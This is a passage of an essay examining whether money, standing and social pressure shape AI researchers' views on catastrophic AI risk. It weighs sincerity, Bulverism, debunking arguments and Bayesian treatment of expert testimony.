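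Donors' investments complicate the accusation further. The commentator Bass (2026) alleged that safety groups cannot afford to let Anthropic fail, because Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, holds Anthropic shares worth more than $7.7 billion by Bass's own estimate. He thinks this money finances a growing "AI Doom Machine". But if safety groups did depend on those shares, they would have a reason to go easy on Anthropic and express only moderate worry, and no reason to support a ban on its products.

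This problem will probably grow. Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a charitable fund, and its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of theirs, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Pollard describes nonprofits from global health to animal welfare preparing to ask the company's employees for some of their new wealth, and safety groups will probably do the same. Many more of the people who judge whether AI companies are safe would then be paid with money those companies made.

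Academics have a wider choice of funding. For example, a 2023 National Science Foundation programme paid for safety research without requiring applicants to be worried about extinction.

### Attention, standing and membership

Of the rewards on Ng's list, attention is the easiest for a researcher to obtain. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. Constantin reports that his post received 150 million views, more than any machine learning paper could realistically get. Ng took the warnings that followed for a publicity campaign, but Constantin's publication had investigated them and found that people were imitating one another without coordinating. This finding is still compatible with Ng's theory of escalation, because people imitate what they have seen succeed.

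Warning about AI risk could improve a researcher's standing in the safety community but damage it elsewhere. Sara Hooker, who then led the research nonprofit Cohere for AI, told VentureBeat that existential risk was a "fringe topic" at the ICLR conference in May 2023, and that the few researchers who discussed it there felt marginalised. Someone who belonged to both the safety community and the wider research field would have had to decide whose approval mattered more.

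The safety community did not reward every kind of warning either. *What just happened?*, an essay by one of its members, describes a long reluctance to challenge power, most obvious in how little people criticised the companies building advanced AI. For years, it was apparently more acceptable to say that AI might kill everyone than to say that a particular company, where many friends worked, should stop building it.

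Taylor saw pressure in the wider field to expect a lot of AI. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the AI methods of the day could not produce human-level intelligence. He later recalled that his AI colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology "dared not be seen having lunch with me". More recent critics of deep learning have been told to offer a better method or keep their objections to conference papers. If doubting AI's potential is bad for a career, researchers will tend to overestimate that potential, and people who expect powerful AI are more likely to worry about it. But the field also treated people badly for worrying about AI, so this pressure would favor enthusiasm at least as much as alarm.

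Safety researchers can also gain from drawing boundaries, as Yampolskiy does when he calls skeptics the "wrong experts". Critics draw boundaries around safety researchers in turn. Andreessen calls them a cult and compares their beliefs with those of religious movements that expect the end of the world. David Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, makes a milder version of the argument in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026). He accepts that company researchers who warn of extinction are sincere and not just marketing. He thinks outsiders should still be wary, because nearly all of the safety community also belongs to the Rationalist community, a movement with its own ideas about reasoning and superintelligence.

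Karpf's explanation of why researchers are worried doesn't depend on money, and it resembles Krueger's account of why machine learning researchers were unconcerned. Both think that people absorb a view from those around them and assume that somebody has checked it. The contrast between company researchers and academics in the interviews by Field and colleagues is consistent with this.

Finally, worry can be flattering. Andreessen quotes a remark about Robert Oppenheimer's regret over the atomic bomb, which he attributes to the mathematician John von Neumann: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." A researcher who fears having helped to end the world also believes that their work was extremely important. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, suggested a different motive, a wish to atone, when she called Hinton's warnings a "redemption tour". For someone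 who has spent a career on AI safety, the comfortable belief is that the danger is real and that their work might avert it. They might find it painful to learn that there had never been any danger, even though this would be good news for humanity.

The table sets these incentives beside the ones that favor dismissal.

| Source of the incentive | To dismiss the risk | To warn of it | Best evidence that the first matters | Best evidence that the second matters |
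|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary and shares | Restriction could cost employees their jobs and savings | Executives may gain investors or favorable rules, and safety staff need a reason for their jobs | OpenAI's exit agreements, which restricted criticism of the company | In a 2023 survey of 51 experts, company safety staff supported safety measures most strongly |
| Grants | Most funders pay for AI's benefits | A few donors pay for reducing its dangers | Funding effects in research on drugs and tobacco | Tallinn's published priorities |
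| Publication and standing | Benchmark results are easier to publish | Warnings win attention, and respect among safety researchers | 98 of 100 highly cited papers did not mention negative effects | The audience for Coxon's resignation |
| Borders | Excluding the idea protects the field's reputation | Only safety researchers count as experts | The Stanford panel's unsupported sentence about superhuman robots | Yampolskiy's changing description of who is an expert |
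| Self-image | Researchers want to believe that they do good | They may want to be important, or to have been right | Bengio's account of his own neglect | Andreessen's and Whittaker's readings of other people |

For researchers who dismiss AI risk, the strongest evidence comes from studies of what papers leave out and what company money does in medicine, while for worried researchers it comes from AI safety donors, who mostly disclose what they want. The evidence is most uneven in the last row, where Bengio was describing himself, while Andreessen and Whittaker were describing people they disagreed with.

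### Worry that came before the money

The blogger Scott Alexander defends the worried side in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). His main argument is about timing. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, he took part in a debate about how to prevent superintelligence from destroying humanity, of which a 62-page record survives. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told a podcast that he feared an arms race between AI developers and hoped they could cooperate. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories that would work with an international body. According to Hedley, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money.

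In the field as a whole, concern about AI risk goes back much further. Krueger points out that Alan Turing warned we should expect "machines to take control" at a time when nobody could earn a living by giving such warnings.

This refutes the idea that AI companies invented the fear to sell their products, and makes it hard to believe that Amodei invented his own. But a person can sincerely hold a belief for years and then find it useful. His early concern does not explain why Anthropic says what it says now, or show whether he would have changed his mind if his company and reputation did not depend on the belief. Ng's point about consistency applies best to someone with a 13-year record.

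Timing also explains little about people who arrived later. The number of people working full-time on AI safety nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, so most of today's safety researchers joined after the field had well-funded employers, training programmes and a social scene. They might have come for the arguments, the jobs or the company, and Amodei's opinions in 2013 don't help to decide which. Asking new recruits what they thought before they applied would be more informative. If they were already worried, selection would explain why people in these jobs are worried. If their worry grew mainly after they joined, it could be due to what they learned there or to the people who now paid and praised them.

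Alexander also makes an argument that does not depend on the founders, citing a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Most of them have never received a safety grant, so "paid to be doomers" cannot explain their answers. It could still explain why safety researchers give higher estimates than the survey respondents, or why they work only on safety.

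He weakens the argument by including Hinton among the experts who have no connection to a major AI company, because Hinton had worked at Google for a decade and formed his view there.

### People who gave up pay to warn

Statements against the speaker's own interest are better evidence of sincerity than early statements. Kokotajlo expected to lose most of his family's wealth, and Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in Anthropic shares. When Ng said in 2023 that large companies were creating fear of extinction to avoid competing with free models, Hinton replied that his leaving Google to speak freely was "a data point that does not fit this conspiracy theory", as SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) reported.

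Hinton's departure from Google doesn't fit the idea that everyone who worries about AI risk is part of a conspiracy. But Ng's claim was about companies, and a company can exploit a fear that Hinton sincerely holds. In Andreessen's terms, Hinton would be a "Baptist", a sincere believer who is useful to the "bootleggers" who profit from regulation.

The departures are also a selective sample. People who gave up money to warn the public are easy to count, but nobody can count the employees who were equally worried and stayed, or who became less worried as their shares gained value. Some of those who left gained an audience, a new organisation to run or the respect of people they admired, which Ng would call rewards. Few people seem likely to give up millions of dollars for these rewards without believing what they said. But critics such as Dietterich, Calo and Karpf accept that the worry is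 sincere, and argue that honest people can also be wrong for social or financial reasons.

### An explanation that is easy to vary

People who work on AI risk often reply that an incentive explanation is "easy to vary". If someone says that safety researchers report a high risk because their jobs and status depend on it, one could say with equal confidence that AI developers report a low risk because their profits and status depend on that. The same could be said about nuclear war or climate change. An explanation that can be slightly adjusted to fit any belief gives no information about why people hold the one they do.

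Ng and Huang both think AI executives exaggerate the danger for selfish reasons, but they disagree about what the executives want. Ng says they want more laws, to burden their competitors. Huang told CBS that "they're actually not asking for more laws" and want relief from the existing ones, though he also said he didn't know what their motives were. Calo thinks the warnings distract people from present harms. Executives might want all of these things, but a critic who is sure their motive is selfish before deciding what it is has not learned much from their behavior.

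The objection is less effective against explanations that name who gains and how. Dietterich specifies who pays each group and for what, so his account implies a particular direction of bias for each. Donors who want to prevent extinction pay safety groups, and agencies that want useful software pay most other researchers. Reversing either claim would make it false. His account could also fail a test, for example if safety researchers with secure university funding were as worried as those who depend on donors.

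The capture theory can be tested in the same way. It predicts that companies will support rules that burden their rivals more than themselves and oppose other rules. If a company lobbied for a rule aimed mainly at its own products, that would count against the theory. Anyone who dismissed the lobbying as a cleverer form of marketing would again be adjusting the theory to fit whatever companies did.

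The objection applies just as much to Yampolskiy. He attributes denial to stock options, but people with large holdings in AI companies are on both sides of the debate over AI risk. His explanation has the same problem as Huang's unless he can say in advance which shareholders will deny the risk.

### Documents, measurements and suspicion

The best documents on the dismissive side are OpenAI's exit agreements and the US government's 2025 instructions to its safety institute's partners. Both concern what people say, and neither shows anyone being paid to deny the risk of extinction. The documents on the worried side are grant records and donors' statements of what they want. These show that safety researchers have an interest in being worried, which none of them would dispute, but not whether that interest affected their judgement.

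Critics of the industry also have much more data to draw on, although it doesn't always support them. Surveys comparing company researchers with academics have mostly found little difference in how they rate the risk. No comparable study has isolated the effect of safety funding on belief. The safety researchers in Field's survey were more worried than other respondents, but that could be entirely because worried people choose safety work. The charge that researchers worry because they benefit from it has survived partly because hardly anyone has tested it.

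Much of the rest is suspicion. Yampolskiy's comparison with oil companies, Andreessen's bootleggers and Huang's "ulterior reasons" all rest on the inference that because people benefit from a belief, the benefit influenced it. A reader who accepts one of these claims on that basis has about as much reason to accept the others.

A natural experiment could provide better evidence. Andreessen mentions that the worried side's wealthy donors had included Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in November 2022. His grants stopped at once, for reasons unrelated to AI. If money sustains worry, the researchers who lost his funding should have become less worried over the following years than researchers with other donors, or at least more likely to leave the subject. The comparison is needed because OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month, which gave everybody new evidence.

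## What a motive tells us about who is right

If the researchers who lost Bankman-Fried's grants became less worried about AI than colleagues with other donors, that would be good evidence that money had sustained their worry. It would not show that AI is safe, because people can hold a true belief for a bad reason.

### Bulverism

The genetic fallacy is accepting or rejecting a claim purely because of where it came from. A council commits it by ignoring objections to a new bus timetable just because they came from property developers. The developers may care mostly about the value of their houses, but they may still be right that the last bus leaves before the last train arrives.

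In 1941 the writer C. S. Lewis named a common version of this mistake Bulverism, after Ezekiel Bulver, a boy he invented. Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother answer, "Oh you say that because you are a man." He concludes that he never needs to refute anybody, because he can assume that his opponents are wrong and then explain how they became so silly.

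Lewis thought a mistake should be explained only after it has been shown to be one. If a man adds up his accounts and concludes that he has a lot of money in the bank, others have to check his sums, not study his psychology, to find out whether this is wishful thinking. If the sums are wrong, his wishes may explain why. In a passage quoted by a reader under the blog post *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), Lewis added that a Bulverist tries to show that "the other man has causes and not reasons". The symmetry principle also rules out this double standard.

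The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne describes a more respectable-looking version of this argument in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015). Someone reasons that they are right, so their opponent is wrong, and since the opponent is clever and has seen the same evidence, the mistake must be due to bias. Ballantyne points out that this reasoning would let anyone dismiss every opponent, including people who know far more than they do.

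Yampolskiy and Andreessen could both reply that they assessed the arguments before discussing motives, since each also argues about the risk itself. But there is no agreed calculation of the risk of AI catastrophe, and most people who have to form an opinion about it could not check one.

### When listeners cannot check

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked what a novice should do when two experts disagree. The novice usually can't tell whether the experts' technical premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. That leaves indirect evidence, such as how well each expert answers the other's points, what other experts think, and each expert's credentials, record, interests and biases. If the novice has nothing else to go on, and only one expert has a reason to lie or an interest that could distort an honest judgement, it is reasonable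 to trust the other more.

Lewis's rule has an exception for testimony that listeners cannot check. A motive does not refute an argument, but it can reduce the weight of such testimony. People seem to treat attacks on a speaker roughly this way. *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem* describes an experiment that measured how far such attacks moved people's beliefs. The results could not be explained by the theory that a fallacious personal attack should not change anyone's belief at all.

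How much weight the testimony should lose depends on whether the person would hold the belief even if it were false. This test comes from the philosophy of debunking arguments, which use a belief's origin to undermine its justification. *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation* mentions the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who said he accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth partly because he had studied at Oxford rather than Harvard. If Oxford would have taught him the distinction whether or not it was sound, his accepting it gives an outsider very little evidence for it, though Cohen could still have had a good argument for it.

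Ballantyne takes a simpler case from another philosopher, David Christensen. At a school music contest, you think Kirsten played much better than Aksel, and the man beside you thinks the opposite. Then you learn that he is Aksel's father. He would probably have preferred Aksel's performance however it went, so you can discount his opinion without assuming that yours is correct. Ballantyne adds that the father might also be a professional judge trained to avoid favoritism. Critics who cite a researcher's shares as a source of bias should likewise look for anything that might counteract it, but they seldom do.

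### A worked example

Few experts ignore the evidence completely, so it is more useful to ask how much likelier they are to say something if it is true than if it is false. Suppose that a listener thinks a high risk and a low risk of AI catastrophe are equally likely. An independent expert denies that the risk is high with probability 0.8 if it is really low, and 0.3 if it is really high. All these numbers are invented. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability of "low" after a denial:

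(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73

Now suppose a company pays the expert to deny the risk. The expert does so with probability 0.98 if the risk is low and 0.80 if it is high. A denial now raises the probability that the risk is low only to 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.80), or about 55%. But a warning raises the probability that the risk is high to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.02), or about 91%. The results are reversed for an expert with the opposite incentive.

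| Expert | Chance of denial if risk is low | Chance of denial if risk is high | "Low" after a denial | "High" after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.80 | 0.30 | 73% | 78% |
| Paid to deny | 0.98 | 0.80 | 55% | 91% |
| Paid to warn | 0.20 | 0.02 | 91% | 55% |

A denial from an expert paid to deny is weak evidence, because the listener would probably have heard it whether or not it was true. A warning from that expert is stronger evidence than one from an independent expert, because it goes against the expert's own interest. The payment still makes the expert less useful overall, because such warnings are rare. Before the expert speaks, the listener should expect one only 11% of the time. A listener who always sided with whichever answer looked more probable after the expert spoke would be right 59% of the time with the paid expert and 75% of the time with the independent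 one.

The 91% also depends on the expert hardly ever warning without good cause. Suppose one in ten such experts would warn regardless, because they had quarrelled with their employer or wanted attention. A warning would then raise the probability of "high" to only about 70%, less than an independent expert's warning would. It therefore matters how much a speaker gave up. Hinton was thinking of retiring anyway when he gave his warnings, so they are a less clear case than Kokotajlo's refusal to sign.

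The listener also has to know whether the speaker's incentive favors alarm or reassurance. When an employee of Anthropic warns of catastrophe, a listener who thinks the company wants reassurance should move to 91%, while one who thinks it profits from alarm should move to 55%. A listener to whom the two incentives seem equally likely should move to 59%. Since critics still disagree about what AI companies gain from warnings, 59% may be closer to the right figure.

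A listener who began at 10% rather than 50% would move to about 53% after a warning from the expert paid to deny. In practice, a skeptic might instead decide that the expert was unreliable. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) examined how people revise their trust in a source according to how expected its claim is. Trusting a source less after a surprising claim is sensible up to a point, since the surprise is some evidence that the source is bad. But a skeptic who does this every time will never learn anything from a statement against interest.

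### Many experts with one incentive

Suppose a listener starts at even odds and ten experts deny that the risk is high. If the experts are independent, each denial multiplies the odds that the risk is low by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, and all ten raise the probability that it is low to over 99.9%. If a company pays all ten but each makes up their own mind, each denial multiplies the odds by only about 1.2, and all ten raise the probability to about 88%, the same as two independent experts would. If the company's communications department decides what all ten will say, the first denial raises the probability to 55% and the other nine don't change it.

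Goldman proves a general version of this last result. When two experts both believe a claim, the weight of the second opinion depends on how likely the second expert is to share the first one's belief if the claim is true, compared with if it is false. If the two probabilities are equal, the second opinion adds nothing. This holds even when the second expert doesn't always follow the first. Someone who agrees with the first expert 40% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, adds nothing by agreeing.

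Experts can also lack independence without copying anyone. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines one woman who judges the sex of chickens by their head movements, and millions of other people who judge it by how the chickens strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies either one. When she calls a chicken female and the millions call it male, an onlooker should consider it equally likely to be female or male. Barnett's rule is that a group's agreement counts as one opinion if we could have predicted with certainty that the group would agree.

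Some philosophers dispute the claim that dependent opinions add nothing. Jennifer Lackey, whose view Barnett discusses, argues that a person who checks a source before relying on it adds support, because the check might have failed. In *When experts disagree* (2006), Coady argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Lackey's point seems right about people who do check, so the opinion of a researcher who worked through the case for catastrophe should count for more than that of one who picked up a view from colleagues, whether the first researcher accepted the case or rejected it.

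Goldman thinks a bias that runs through a whole field matters more than one expert's financial interest, because a novice will find it harder to detect. He suggests that a field competing for funding might habitually exaggerate the strength of its evidence to outsiders. Mainstream machine learning and AI safety both compete for funding. We therefore can't treat the 2,778 respondents to the AI Impacts survey as independent witnesses, nor can we treat several hundred safety researchers that way when they learned the arguments from the same few websites.

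### Sincere experts, biased selection

Testimony can be uninformative even if every expert is honest and unpaid. Suppose a company wants five experts to tell a legislature that the risk is low, and can choose from 100 independent experts like the one in the table. If the risk is low, about 80 of them will sincerely say so, and if it is high, about 30 will still sincerely say it is low. The company will almost certainly find its five either way, so their testimony should leave the listener at even odds. A safety group could just as easily find five experts to warn the legislature.

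The five experts pass the debunking test reasonably well, but the company's search for them fails it. Each expert would have been less likely to deny the risk if it were high. As Ballantyne notes, a juror who knows that a lawyer picked the expert witnesses may discount what they say without suspecting any of them of bias. Knowing how many experts the company approached would help, because on average it would need to ask about 6 to find its five if the risk were low, and about 17 if it were high.

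Funders can bias a field in a similar way by choosing whom to support. In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner used the history of medicine and a mathematical model to argue that industry money can do this without corrupting any scientist. It requires only that scientists use different methods and that the field rewards merit. A company can fund scientists whose methods already tend to favor its product, and the money helps them publish more and get better jobs. Holman and Bruner also argue that independent funding, the obvious remedy, can make the bias worse unless it comes with other restrictions.

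An AI company could do this by giving free computing time to academics whose safety tests its models usually pass. These academics could all be sincere, and some could be excellent researchers. The problem would exist even if the company had not influenced their opinions.

### Arguments and forecasts

A listener who can check the argument needs none of these calculations. The standard statement of this point is *Argument Screens Off Authority*, a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning about AI. In his example, a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks. We should believe the geologist if neither gives reasons, but the geologist's fame adds very little if both give equally good technical cases and the references check out.

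An expert's opinion is evidence that good arguments exist, but it loses most of its value once we have the arguments themselves. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a sprinkler that runs for part of the night. The pavement is more likely to be slippery at night, but only because the sprinkler might be on. Once we know that it is on, knowing the time of day doesn't help us predict whether the pavement is slippery. Similarly, once we have an expert's arguments, the expert's motives lose most of their relevance. Yudkowsky himself has an obvious interest in persuading people to judge his warnings by argument rather than by his credentials, but readers can still check his reasoning about the sprinkler.

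An experiment can be just as open if the researchers publish their code and instructions, because a skeptic can then rerun it, whoever paid for the original. A skeptic can't check a bare probability of extinction this way. The forecaster's record on other questions, another item on Goldman's list, would help a little. But hardly anyone has a record on unprecedented disasters, and nobody will ever be able to score a forecast of extinction as correct.

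The contrast is less sharp in practice. Readers can check a published experiment but not the ones a company withheld. Yudkowsky admitted that an expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and that judging a step in an argument can take decades of experience. The economist Robin Hanson objected in a comment that full technical cases for a competent audience are rare, and that published arguments often include only a small part of what convinced their author. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought that people usually defer to authority too much. He also said his advice fails for global warming, because there are too many observations for an outsider to check.

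AI risk has some of the same difficulty. Outsiders can check individual experiments and arguments, but someone still has to combine them into an overall judgement, and that step depends heavily on intuition. Readers who can follow only part of a case need to consider both the argument and the person making it. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (2009) gives a Bayesian account in which the two interact to determine how strong an argument is. Motives therefore matter least for the experiments and most for the final estimate of the risk, the percentage that newspapers quote.

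### Whether to discuss motives at all

There is a good case for leaving motives out of the debate. Ng, despite his suspicions, concedes that a particular person's motives are hard to guess. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Arguments* (2022) asks readers how often other people correctly guess why the readers believe something important. Most will probably say not very often. Lewis feared that both sides would use Bulverism against each other and together discredit reason itself.

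Ballantyne adds evidence that people are bad at judging bias. They look for it in themselves by introspection, which rarely detects it, and in others by observing their behavior. They also find it more readily in people they disagree with. In one experiment, students who opposed the American president's decision to invade Iraq attributed it more to self-interest than students who supported it did. Ballantyne compares a person who feels unbiased to a pilot at high altitude whose brain may be short of oxygen. Rechecking the pilot's calculations doesn't help, because they will seem fine to the pilot either way, so the pilot needs an oxygen detector.

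He still thinks it reasonable to discount some testimony, such as that of oil-funded researchers who reject human-caused climate change. But he thinks the climate evidence is strong enough to show that those researchers are mistaken without considering their funding. Yampolskiy's comparison of AI researchers with oil companies lacks that support, because nobody has evidence as strong about AI catastrophe.

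Disclosing interests avoids much of this guesswork. Readers can learn that a researcher owns shares in an AI company or depends on a grant from a donor worried about AI risk without knowing the researcher's thoughts. Goldman notes that an expert's interests are often among the easiest relevant facts for a novice to find. In the same letter in The Batch, Ng encourages people to state their motives and says he is strongly in favor of the AI community and open source.

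Readers can learn from a disclosure which way a researcher's interest points, but not how strongly it affects what the researcher says. If they treat every declared interest as proof of bias, they will throw away good evidence, and in AI they would have little expert testimony left. For a few decisions, people can go beyond disclosing an interest and step aside. Ballantyne points out that deans and journal editors do this when they have a personal interest, so nobody has to decide whether they are biased. An AI company could likewise let outsiders decide whether its new model is safe enough to release. But the whole field cannot step aside from the question of whether AI could cause a catastrophe, because almost everyone who understands the technology has something to gain from one answer or the other.
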